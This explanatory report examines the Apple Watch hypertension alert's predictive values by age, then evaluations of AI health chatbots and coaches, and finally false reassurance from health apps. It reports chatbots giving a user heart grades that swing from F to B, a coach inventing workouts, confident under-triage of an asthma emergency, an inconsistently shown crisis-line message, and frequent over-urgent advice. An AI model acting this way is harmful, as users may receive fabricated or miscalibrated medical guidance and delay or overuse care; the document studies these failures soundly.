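In each formula, the top line is the share of people who get that result and for whom it is correct, and the bottom line is the share who get that result, correct or not. In Apple's study the prevalence was 31.4%, which gives a positive predictive value of 70.9%. But Apple deliberately recruited some people at higher risk, so the prevalence in the general public may be different.

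Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues calculated the predictive values for the US population in a JAMA research letter in February 2026. They combined Apple's accuracy figures with data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey from 2017 onwards (HealthDay's *Apple Watch may not identify all individuals with undiagnosed hypertension* (2026)). The analysis covered people eligible to use the feature, who were adults aged 22 or over who were not pregnant and were not aware of having high blood pressure. Overall, the positive predictive value was 69.1% and the negative predictive value was 79.0%.

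These results imply a hypertension prevalence of about 29.5%. Among 1,000 such users, 295 would have hypertension, and the watch would alert 122 of them and miss 173. Of the 705 without hypertension, 54 would get a false alert and 651 would get no alert. So 122 of the 176 users who got an alert would have hypertension, and 651 of the 824 who got no alert would not have it.

A month without an alert raises the probability that someone in this group does not have hypertension by only about 8.5 percentage points, from the base rate of 70.5% to 79% (the negative predictive value).

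Likelihood ratios show how strong the evidence is, whatever the prevalence:

- For an alert: sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.412 / 0.077 = 5.35
- For silence: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.588 / 0.923 = 0.64

An alert is 5.35 times as likely in someone with hypertension as in someone without it. A ratio of 1 would make the result worthless as evidence. Multiplying the starting odds, p / (1 − p), by the ratio for a result gives the odds after that result. A prevalence of 29.5% is odds of 0.418. An alert raises the odds to 2.24, a probability of 2.24 / 3.24, or 69%. No alert lowers the odds to 0.27, a probability of 21%. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* describes an alert as moderate evidence for hypertension and the absence of one as weak evidence against it.

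The ratio for an alert is sensitive to small changes in specificity. It would be 4.4 if the true specificity were 90.6%, the lower end of Apple's confidence interval, and 6.5 if it were 93.7%, the upper end.

### The same alert at 25 and at 65

Undiagnosed hypertension is much more common in older people, so the probability that someone who gets an alert has it depends on their age. The percentages in this table come from Cohen's analysis, as reported in University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (2026). The counts come from applying Apple's overall accuracy to the rounded prevalences.

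| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of hypertension before monitoring | 14% | 45% |
| Probability after an alert | 47% | 81% |
| Probability after silence | 10% | 34% |
| True alerts per 1,000 users | 58 | 185 |
| False alerts per 1,000 users | 66 | 42 |
| Missed cases per 1,000 users | 82 | 265 |
| Correct silences per 1,000 users | 794 | 508 |

An alert for a user under 30 is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but it is still worth checking with a blood pressure cuff because a 47% chance of hypertension is high for someone that young. A user of 60 or over who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of hypertension, more than twice the average for people under 30, so the lack of an alert is little reassurance.

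Probabilities also differ between ethnic groups. For non-Hispanic Black adults, an alert raises the probability from 36% to 75%, and the lack of one lowers it to 26%. For Hispanic adults, an alert raises it from 24% to 63%, and the lack of one lowers it to 17%. Adam Bress of the University of Utah, the letter's senior author, attributes the differences in prevalence largely to social conditions.

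These probabilities are model estimates, and the real ones could differ, partly because the watch is not equally accurate at every age. The figures for each group match what Apple's overall sensitivity and specificity would produce. But after adjustment for other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. If the true sensitivity among people 60 and over were 52% and the specificity 86%, an alert would raise the probability from 45% to 75%, slightly less than in the table, and the absence of an alert would lower it to 31%.

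The survey also relies on several blood pressure readings taken by staff during one examination, whereas Apple's volunteers measured their own at home for a month. Some people have high readings only when a stranger takes them, so the survey may overstate how many people have hypertension by Apple's definition.

People who use wearables to track their health report better health than non-users, so they are not typical of the public. If only 20% of eligible watch owners had undiagnosed hypertension, 57% of alerts would be correct, and 14% of the eligible owners who got no alert would have hypertension.

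Future versions may require a different calculation. The FDA's clearance lets Apple make certain changes, such as giving the model demographic data, without a new application if tests show the revised feature is no worse than the original. If an alert already took the user's age into account, a doctor who started from the prevalence at that age and applied the overall likelihood ratio would count age twice.

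### A year of monitoring

The watch repeats its assessment every 30 days, which gives a healthy user more chances of a false alert. If the errors in each period were independent, the chance of at least one false alert in *n* periods would be

1 − 0.923ⁿ

If false alerts in different periods are independent, a healthy user's chance of getting at least one is 7.7% after one period, 38% after six and 62% after twelve. Most healthy users would then get a false alert within a year.

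The real figure is lower because the errors are not independent. A healthy person with unusually stiff arteries for their age may produce a pulse wave that resembles hypertension, and will probably produce a similar one next month. Someone who scored well below the threshold in January is likely to be below it in February too. In the extreme case, the same 77 of every 1,000 healthy users would get an alert every month, and the share who had ever received one would stay at 7.7%.

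Apple tested how false alerts accumulate in a two-year study, which the FDA summarises. It included 187 people without hypertension, each with data from six separate 30-day periods. After adjustment to match the main study's population, 86.4% of them never received an alert (95% confidence interval 80.2% to 92.5%). The other 13.6% received at least one, far fewer than the 38% expected if errors in each period were independent. Most of them got their first alert in the first month, and new false alerts tended to become rarer each month. Among 1,000 eligible Americans, the number of people with a false alert would therefore rise from 54 in the first month to about 96 after six periods. The study was small and stopped at six periods, so it doesn't establish the figure for a full year.

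The features that hide a person's hypertension from the sensor in one month probably hide it in the next, which makes a year without an alert less reassuring. If missed cases were independent from month to month, the watch would catch 99.8% of them within twelve months, and a year without an alert would lower a 65-year-old's chance of hypertension from 45% to less than 1%. If the features never changed, the chance would fall only to 34%, the same as after one month without an alert. The actual figure is presumably somewhere in between. The FDA's summary gives a long-term specificity but no long-term sensitivity, so users cannot tell how much reassurance to take from a year without an alert.

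### Missed cases against false alerts

Apple could have caught more hypertension by lowering the threshold. Its developers plotted sensitivity against the rate of false alerts at different thresholds (a receiver operating characteristic curve) and chose a threshold that favoured specificity, which limits false alerts.

Suppose a lower threshold had given a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. Among the same 1,000 users, true alerts would rise from 122 to 177 and false alerts from 54 to 141, so only 56% of alerts would be correct. The absence of an alert would become somewhat more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.50, but a 65-year-old who received no alert would still have a 29% chance of hypertension.

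Sumbul Desai, Apple's vice president of health, has given two main reasons for the choice. *From the Ward to the Wrist* (Handler, 2025) reports her concern that false alerts on a product with so many users would erode trust and flood clinics. In an interview with Phelan for *Apple explains how its new Watch can measure how hard your heart is beating*, she said Apple wanted people to be able to trust a notification if they received one, and accepted that it would miss some people.

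The concern about clinics depends on what people do after an alert. Apple's app guides them to record cuff readings for seven days before they see a clinician. If most users do this, many who get false alerts will find out at home, after buying a cuff and worrying mildly for a week, and a lower threshold would be easier to justify. If most go straight to a doctor, Apple's higher threshold makes more sense. For patients who arrive with an alert, Bress recommends measuring carefully with a cuff in the office, then considering home or 24-hour monitoring to confirm the diagnosis.

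Even with high specificity, the watch could send many false alerts. Apple expected to notify more than a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in the first year, according to Medical Economics (2025). If the proportions in Cohen's analysis held, a million true alerts would come with about 440,000 false ones, and the watch would miss about 1.4 million people with hypertension among the same users.

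Apple's best argument is that many of the million would otherwise have had no warning. Apple (2026) pointed out when it launched the feature in Australia that hypertension often has no symptoms, that many people don't see a doctor regularly, and that even a clinic visit can miss the condition. Desai calls the alert "better than zero", provided Apple is open about its performance. Cisnal and colleagues cite an international screening campaign that measured 1.5 million adults, 32% of whom had never had their blood pressure taken before. Among people like these, finding 41% of cases is a real gain, and the 59% the watch misses are no worse off than before.

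It is less clear how many of them own a recent Apple Watch. A worldwide campaign reaches many people who could not afford one, and buyers of health gadgets may be more likely than average to have regular check-ups. The argument also depends on users not taking the lack of an alert as a reason to skip a cuff test they would otherwise have had. Apple reminds them during set-up that the feature won't notify everyone with hypertension, but its validation study measured only accuracy, not whether users went on to get a diagnosis or treatment.

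The potential benefit also varies with age. US guidelines recommend a blood pressure check every three to five years for adults under 40 with no additional risk factors, and every year from 40. In a five-year gap, the watch could complete about 60 assessments and might lead to a 30-year-old being diagnosed years earlier. A 65-year-old who goes for yearly checks has less to gain, because a cuff should detect high blood pressure within months anyway. The watch may therefore help younger adults most, even though its alerts are least likely to be right at that age.

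## How AI chatbots and coaches interpret health data and advise users

An AI health coach, a chatbot that interprets a user's health data and gives advice, is harder to test for accuracy than a hypertension alert, which a watch either sends or doesn't. The coach may answer the same question differently each time, and it can make mistakes in the arithmetic, the medical interpretation or the advice about how soon to get help.

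### How the data reaches the model

The simplest way to get wearable data into a chatbot is to paste in a summary, such as "average sleep 6 hours 40 minutes". The chatbot then has only the summary to work from, so it cannot distinguish thirty similar nights from nights that alternate between 5 hours and 8 hours 20 minutes, which give the same average.

A data connector links the chatbot to an app such as Apple Health. Some connectors put the whole record into the model's context, which is the text it processes before answering. Others let the model request particular items, such as last week's step count. In a more elaborate design, the model writes a short program, other software runs it on the record, and the model receives only the result.

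Programs help because a language model produces text by predicting what comes next, which is an unreliable way to do long sums. To average 30 nights of sleep, the model has to pick the right 30 numbers out of a table and keep a correct running total. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites research showing that such errors compound with the number of steps. If a model got each addition right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a sum of 30 additions right 74% of the time and one of 90 additions right 40% of the time. A watch that records heart rate once a minute produces 43,200 readings in 30 days, which a program can average as reliably as it averages 30.

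A program's arithmetic can be correct even when the calculation is the wrong one for the question. For example, if it adds the step counts from a user's phone and watch, it will count many steps twice.

### Agents that write and run code

*Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri et al., 2024) describes the Personal Health Insights Agent, a Google research system. The model first writes a plan, then issues a command to run Python code on the user's data or search the web. The software adds the result to the model's context, and the cycle repeats until the model has enough to answer. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes similar steps in the company's commercial coach. To answer whether a user sleeps better after exercise, the coach checks that recent data exists, chooses a metric, contrasts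 the relevant days and compares the result with the user's baseline and with population figures.

Merrill and colleagues compared their agent with two simpler designs. One put the user's data into the prompt as a table and relied on the model's own arithmetic. The other had the model write a single program, without revising its approach or searching the web. The test had 4,000 questions with definite answers, such as the average time in deep sleep over the past 14 days. The agent answered more than 84% correctly, far better than direct reasoning from the table. It was wrong on up to one question in six, and a user would rarely notice an average that was slightly off. The data came from four synthetic users, whom a model had generated from the records of 30,000 real ones.

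Google's later prototype, which Heydari and colleagues described in Nature in October 2026, divides the work among three agents. One analyses data, one supplies medical knowledge and one coaches the user. A coordinating program assigns tasks and combines the replies. The researchers compared the data and medical knowledge agents with the same Gemini model working alone.

| Test | Gemini alone | Specialist agent |
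|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of analysis plans | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Plans that dealt properly with whether there was enough data | 5.3% | 66.5% |
| Code tests passed at the first attempt | 58.4% | 75.5% |
| Health exam questions answered correctly | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Health summaries that clinicians rated useful or very useful | 30% | 65% |

The design improved data handling far more than medical knowledge. The biggest gain was in checking for missing data, which the model alone almost never did properly. Without that check, someone who left their watch on the charger for half the month could get a monthly average with no warning about the missing data. Five clinicians also judged the safety of the agent's summaries, which covered 30 people. They saw little or no potential for harm in 83%, mild potential harm in 15% and moderate to severe potential harm in 2%. These are opinions about what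 might happen if someone relied on a summary, and nobody followed up actual users.

Another approach is to give the chatbot the output of a model trained on sensor signals. *SensorFM* (Liu and McDuff, 2026) describes one that Google trained on more than a trillion minutes of data from five million people, and suggests using it to ground a health agent's answers. The chatbot would then receive predictions about the user's health instead of long columns of numbers, but any errors in the predictions would carry over into its advice.

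### How current models do

The best models of late 2026 have largely overcome the problem with simple arithmetic. Kodathala and colleagues tested nine models on 100 questions about ten synthetic people, each with 45 days of daily data. They gave each model the whole record, then tools for fetching parts of it, and finally their own product, AskWearables, which computes answers with fixed code. The results for four of the models were:

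| Model | Whole record | Tools to fetch data | Answers from fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 44% | 98% |

Gemini scored lower with the whole record because some runs reached a limit on output length before giving an answer. Llama, an older model that anyone can download, handled the numbers poorly.

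The researchers gave the data faults that are common in real records, including missing days, a change of watch and duplicate step counts. One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, added the phone's steps to the watch's and reported 11,405 for a day when the person had taken 7,409. The three leading models did better with gaps, and each identified all five questions that could not be answered from the data.

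The nine models were less accurate on trends. With the whole record, they correctly identified whether heart rate variability had risen, fallen or stayed flat over four weeks only 44% of the time. AskWearables scored 100%, but the comparison favours it because the study's definition of a flat trend matches the product's own rule. The leading models also did worse on a sample of questions from the Personal Health Insights Agent test, where GPT-6.2 Astra answered 65% correctly and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 67% with the whole record. High scores on simple questions therefore don't guarantee correct answers to more complicated ones, even when no medical judgement is needed.

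### One user's heart grades, from F to B

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect health apps and medical records to ChatGPT. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tried it that month and described the results in a column that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. His test covered only one user, so it cannot show how often problems occur.

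Fowler gave ChatGPT access to ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity. ChatGPT gave him an F. When he questioned the grade, ChatGPT described it as a blunt reading of device data and offered a more useful one if he connected his medical records. After he connected them, his grade for cardiovascular health rose to a D. When he asked the same question repeatedly, the grade varied between F and B. Anthropic's Claude first gave him a C, and its later grades ranged from C to B−.

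Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F. He considered Fowler's risk of a heart attack so low that an insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless" and said the product was not ready to give medical advice.

ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it relied heavily on his watch's estimate of VO₂ max, which independent researchers have found to be 13% too low on average. It also gave weight to heart rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to use this way. Fowler's recorded resting heart rate had jumped whenever he bought a new watch, and ChatGPT treated these jumps as changes in his body. Claude gave his VO₂ max a D+, and Fowler thought it also relied too much on the watch's estimate.

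The changing grades were a separate problem from any error in the VO₂ max estimate. Across conversations, ChatGPT lost track of Fowler's age, gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left out blood tests it had access to. Fowler could discover that the grades were unstable by repeating the question, but averaging them would not have removed any error in the estimate.

OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make responses more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbot outputs inherently vary. Both companies said their products do not provide clinical assessments. But if slightly different weighting can move a grade from F to B, the grade depends more on the weighting than on the user's heart health. Both chatbots declined to estimate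 the age at which Fowler would die, so they could also have declined to give a grade.

Other evidence suggests that Fowler's experience was not unusual. Kodathala and colleagues asked six open-weight models, which anyone can download, 20 questions about sleep five times each. When the models had the whole record in context, all five answers matched for only 49% of the questions. When fixed code supplied the answers, they matched for 86%. These questions had correct answers, unlike requests for a heart grade or a readiness score.

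MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasts Fowler's column with a much more positive account. Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare, said her daughter, who has a rare autoimmune disease, had been turned down for a clinical trial because she also had ulcerative colitis. The daughter uploaded her records to ChatGPT Health, which suggested that she had a slower-acting form of colitis that the trial did not exclude. It also found a note that her doctors had missed on an old biopsy, recommending a check for autoimmune disease. Gleason's account doesn't establish that the trial's doctors agreed about the colitis. But finding a sentence in a long medical file suits a chatbot better than grading heart health, because a doctor can check the sentence. Fowler also liked ChatGPT for plotting his data and answering narrow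 questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children.

Some users of Google Health Coach complained in 2026 that it had invented workouts and made other errors. Complaints can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is, because nobody outside Google knows how many answers the coach gave or how many users saw an error and said nothing. Users are also more likely to report errors that are easy to spot. People know whether they went swimming yesterday, but few could tell that their average deep sleep was wrong by ten minutes. Google could measure the rate of invented workouts by comparing a random sample of the coach's answers with the users' activity logs.

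### Sixty cases and one letter

Advice on how urgently to seek care is easier to score than a heart grade, because doctors can agree on the right answer in advance. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health at Mount Sinai in New York within days of its launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and medical history and the other with test results and vital signs added. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to decide the right level of urgency.

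The team presented each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a statement minimising the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as lack of insurance. According to the study log, the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini.

Half the responses concerned borderline cases for which the doctors accepted two adjacent levels of urgency. The other half had one right answer:

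| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies drew the most attention. That was 33 of 64 responses, all about just two diagnoses. It under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The 52% excludes four classic emergencies that the researchers also tested: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those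 responses. Including them would lower the under-triage rate to 17%.

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, airflow was well below the patient's personal best, and the blood carbon dioxide level suggested approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) notes that ChatGPT identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

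For patients who could safely stay at home, 95% of responses advised more care than necessary when the message described only symptoms, compared with 34% when it also included test results. Connecting a watch to a chatbot may not bring the same improvement, because the measurements in these vignettes were correct by design. A watch that wrongly showed a normal blood oxygen level could make the advice less safe.

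Adding a statement that minimised the symptoms made the advice more likely to shift in borderline cases, from 3.3% of responses to 13.3%. It did not significantly change under-triage in urgent cases with a single right answer. Race, gender and barriers to care also had no significant effects, although the study was too small to rule them out.

ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a message about a crisis line when a user is at high risk of suicide, but it did so inconsistently. When researchers described a patient who had identified a method of suicide, the message appeared in all 16 responses if they gave only symptoms and history, and in none if they added normal clinical details such as laboratory results.

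### Did the format cause the failures?

Few people talk to a chatbot the way the Mount Sinai team did. Their prompt told ChatGPT to use only the information in the message and to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. In March 2026, researchers at Macquarie University in Australia released a paper arguing that this format, not the models' ability, drove the failures. They have since revised the paper and given it a title that makes a weaker claim. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both the original experiment and a larger one that partly contradicts it.

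The March experiment used 17 new scenarios and five models. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style format and 70.1% when the models received ordinary messages and could reply freely. The difference was large for an asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the case right every time in both formats.

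The second experiment used the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variations, and six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately.

| Message and answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage of the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
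| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, forcing the models to choose a letter reduced missed emergencies, so the revised paper withdraws the general claim that natural conversation restores performance.

Much of the apparent under-triage in free-text answers came from the scoring. Two AI models assigned each answer a letter for a triage category, based on its main recommendation. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis patient with no test results advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The models often scored this as "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text answer counted as a missed emergency received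 that score, and none recommended waiting longer. Across all the vignettes, 60% of free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient hadn't yet checked or reported.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that 52% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because the figure depends too much on two diagnoses and on the form of the answer. But their results don't show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies reliably, because it was unavailable in their region and they could not test it. The asthma case without test results remained a problem in every format. Even with the original prompt, the six models told that patient to go to the emergency department only 4 times out of 12. The doctor who audited the replies did not accept that this was the only defensible advice, so part of the dispute is medical.

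Conditional advice also relies on the patient, who may be breathless and frightened, to read the conditions, decide which one applies and act on it. A fair test would continue the conversation and score where the patient ends up, but neither team did this.

### Triage tests with more models

Later tests cover more chatbots, and they found that excessive urgency is usually the more common mistake. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 written psychiatric cases. The chatbots were:

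- Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6
- GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro
- Grok-3 and Grok-4
- DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2512 and Qwen3-235B

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In each of the 23, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours and reported high confidence. In 97% of the 786 errors, the advice was too urgent. The chatbots did worst with people who needed an assessment within a week, giving the right advice in only 20% of those responses.

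Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. Apple faced the same trade-off when it set the threshold for its hypertension alert. The chatbots ranked cases by urgency well and differed mainly in where they drew the line between levels, which a developer can adjust. Newer versions were not reliably safer. In four model families, the share of emergencies recognised changed by −3.6 to +7.1 percentage points from the older version to the newer one. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot.

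Each message to these chatbots contained every fact needed for the decision and typically ran to more than 560 words, which made the task easier. Real users often begin with a sentence such as "I feel dizzy". CARE-Bench, the test by Hua and colleagues, reveals a patient's information in stages and scores the chatbot's advice at each one, where the right response is sometimes to ask a question.

Hua and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5, Gemini Flash Lite and Gemini Pro, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-32B, Llama 4 Scout, and two medical models, MedGemma 27B and HuatuoGPT-o1. Given only the patient's words, the models' accuracy ranged from 33% to 52%. Adding a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to 46–64%. Even with that instruction, the models asked a question in only 33.5% of the cases that called for one. More often, they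 recommended a non-urgent appointment.

The individual results show why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to safety. With the added instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 57% of cases where self-care or a question was the right response. Gemini Pro did so in only 15% of those cases, but it failed to recommend urgent care in 37% of urgent cases. GPT-5.5 also classified all the replies. Two human reviewers agreed with 95% and 85% of a sample of its classifications, so small differences between models mean little.

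None of these triage tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or a Gemini 4 model. These models score near-perfectly on simple questions about steps and sleep, but averaging a week of data is a different skill from recognising a developing asthma attack, so those scores are not evidence of how well the models triage.

### What happens when people use the chatbot

A chatbot that gives good advice to a researcher may not help a member of the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they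 normally would, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important details, and others received a correct suggestion but did not use it in their final answer.

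The participants were imagining an illness, so their choices may not match those of people in real pain. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. But the models in CARE-Bench, which included 2026 releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still failed to ask a necessary question most of the time. Until someone repeats the Oxford study with current products, a chatbot's score in a test without users is best seen as a measure of how well it does when someone else has already chosen the important facts.

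### What the tests leave out

Most tests of how chatbots handle personal health data involve calculation. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) reviewed eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* Of the 27,801 examples they could sort by type, 99.5% asked for data analysis, such as looking up a value, calculating an average or comparing two periods. Very few asked for advice based on the data, and only 0.2% concerned data quality, such as whether readings were missing or wrong. The count excludes two benchmarks whose full question sets are not public. One of them has more than 360,000 examples about managing diabetes, so the true share of advice questions could be higher.

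Even the calculation questions can be unrealistic. Some use terms that few users would type, such as "std" for standard deviation. One question in the Personal Health Insights Agent set is about how many days the user slept for 519 minutes or less "today", which makes no sense. Real users tend to ask vague questions and refine them as they go. But every benchmark that other researchers could reuse scored a single reply, so none could test whether a chatbot asked a useful question and then used the answer well.

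The few questions about data quality usually had no follow-up. A chatbot might have to find the gaps in a record, but no later question tested whether its advice allowed for them. ChatGPT needed both skills to interpret Fowler's resting heart rate properly. It had to notice that the jumps coincided with new watches, and then avoid treating them as a sign of worse health.

The triage studies have the opposite gap, since they test advice but use written cases instead of wearable records. A more realistic test would combine the two by giving a chatbot a month of watch data with a known sensor fault and a user who mentions chest tightness only when asked. Researchers could score whether the chatbot detects the fault, asks about symptoms and sends the user to the right place for care, and whether the user goes.

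## When reassuring outputs delay care

False reassurance is a user's mistaken belief, caused by an output or the lack of one, that they need no test or care. It harms the user only if the output was wrong or absent, the belief leads them to skip a test or visit they would otherwise have had, and the delay leaves them worse off.

| Step | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| A wrong output, or none | Error rates for many products, mostly in studies rather than daily life |
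| Belief | The trust that users report in surveys and interviews |
| A skipped test or visit | Visits that chatbot users say they skipped |
| A worse outcome | Individual cases |

A high error rate doesn't necessarily mean much harm, because only some of the people who get no alert are reassured, only some of those skip a check, and only some of those come to harm. Suppose 1,000 people with undiagnosed hypertension wear an Apple Watch. At the sensitivity Apple measured, 588 of them would get no alert in the first month. If half of those were reassured by the lack of an alert, a fifth of the reassured skipped a blood pressure check, and a tenth of those who skipped it came to harm, about six people would be harmed. If only one in ten were reassured, about one person would be harmed. The proportions applied to the 588 are guesses.

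Even the evidence on accuracy has gaps. Only 38% of the wearables reviews collected by Kaplan and colleagues assessed risk of bias. For chatbots, *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites an evaluation of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% and clinically significant omissions in 3.45%. Omissions are more likely to cause false reassurance, because a summary that leaves out a warning sign looks like a summary of a healthy person. Liu and Liu note that these rates may not apply to open-ended conversation.

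### Why users believe a normal result

Ryan, Hogg and colleagues interviewed 21 users of health apps in August and September 2022 for *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* (2025). Two spoke of having "blind trust" in an app to manage some aspects of their health. Several said they would be more sceptical of AI recommendations about mental health than about physical health, which they considered easier to quantify. Precise numbers probably strengthen users' trust. A display of 122/78 looks accurate to 1 mmHg, but the wristband that Orini tested had limits of agreement of about 30 mmHg in either direction.

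The participants didn't insist on knowing how an app reached its conclusions, as long as the output seemed reasonable. Judging outputs this way is a sensible way to catch some errors, but it works badly for false reassurance. Someone who feels well will probably take another reading if the screen shows 210/130, but 122/78 won't look wrong to them even if their true blood pressure is 165/100.

Endorsements from health professionals and regulators also influenced trust, as did attitudes towards technology companies. The interviews can't show how common any of these views are, especially among older people, who have the most undiagnosed hypertension. The participants were aged 20 to 36, and the researchers recruited them through a Stanford psychiatry department web page a few months before ChatGPT came out.

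Regulatory status is easy to misunderstand. A buyer who hears that the FDA cleared "the watch" may trust every output equally, even though the agency reviewed only some features. This buyer would have what Karow (2026), writing about wearables in *Too Much Trust?*, calls an "accuracy perception gap".

Chatbots also personalise their answers and sound confident. A reply that mentions the user's own sleep and resting heart rate can seem to come from someone who knows them. Liu and Liu argue that users may mistake this intimacy for clinical oversight or regulatory protection. They add that fluent conversation encourages users to accept answers without checking, and that people without medical training often have no way to check. Liu and Liu did not measure these effects, but there is some experimental support. Tilton, Caplan and Cole (2025), in *Generative AI in consumer health*, cite a study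 that, according to its title, found that people consider AI medical answers as valid as doctors' despite the AI answers' low accuracy.

Chatbots also rarely decline questions they can't answer well. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* describes a test by Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute, who collected 250 answers from five chatbots in February 2025. Only about half were satisfactory, and the chatbots declined to answer only twice. Tiller chose topics that attract misinformation, such as vaccines and raw milk, and the models are now old, so the error rate is a poor guide to current products.

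Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health report that the information is helpful, according to survey data cited by Kikuchi and colleagues. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* quotes KFF researchers who say most users of AI and social media are confident they can tell true health information from false, which may be why few verify it. Users can easily judge whether an answer was clear and quick, but someone who is falsely reassured may find the answer very helpful until they fall ill.

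### The Instant Blood Pressure app

The best-documented case of a falsely reassuring health app is Instant Blood Pressure. Users held the top edge of an iPhone against the left side of the chest and put their right index finger over the camera, and the app displayed a blood pressure reading. It was on sale for $4.99 from June 2014 to July 2015 and spent 156 days among the 50 best-selling iPhone apps, according to Medical Xpress' *How well did an instant blood pressure app work?* (2016). At least 950 people bought it on each of those days, for a total of about 148,000 sales.

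Timothy Plante and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested the app on 85 adults from the university's clinics. They measured each person's blood pressure twice with the app and twice with an automated cuff. HealthDay's *AHA* reports that the app's systolic readings were off by 12 points on average and its diastolic readings by 10. The app gave a normal reading to 77.5% of the people whose cuff reading was hypertensive, which the study defined as 140/90 or above.

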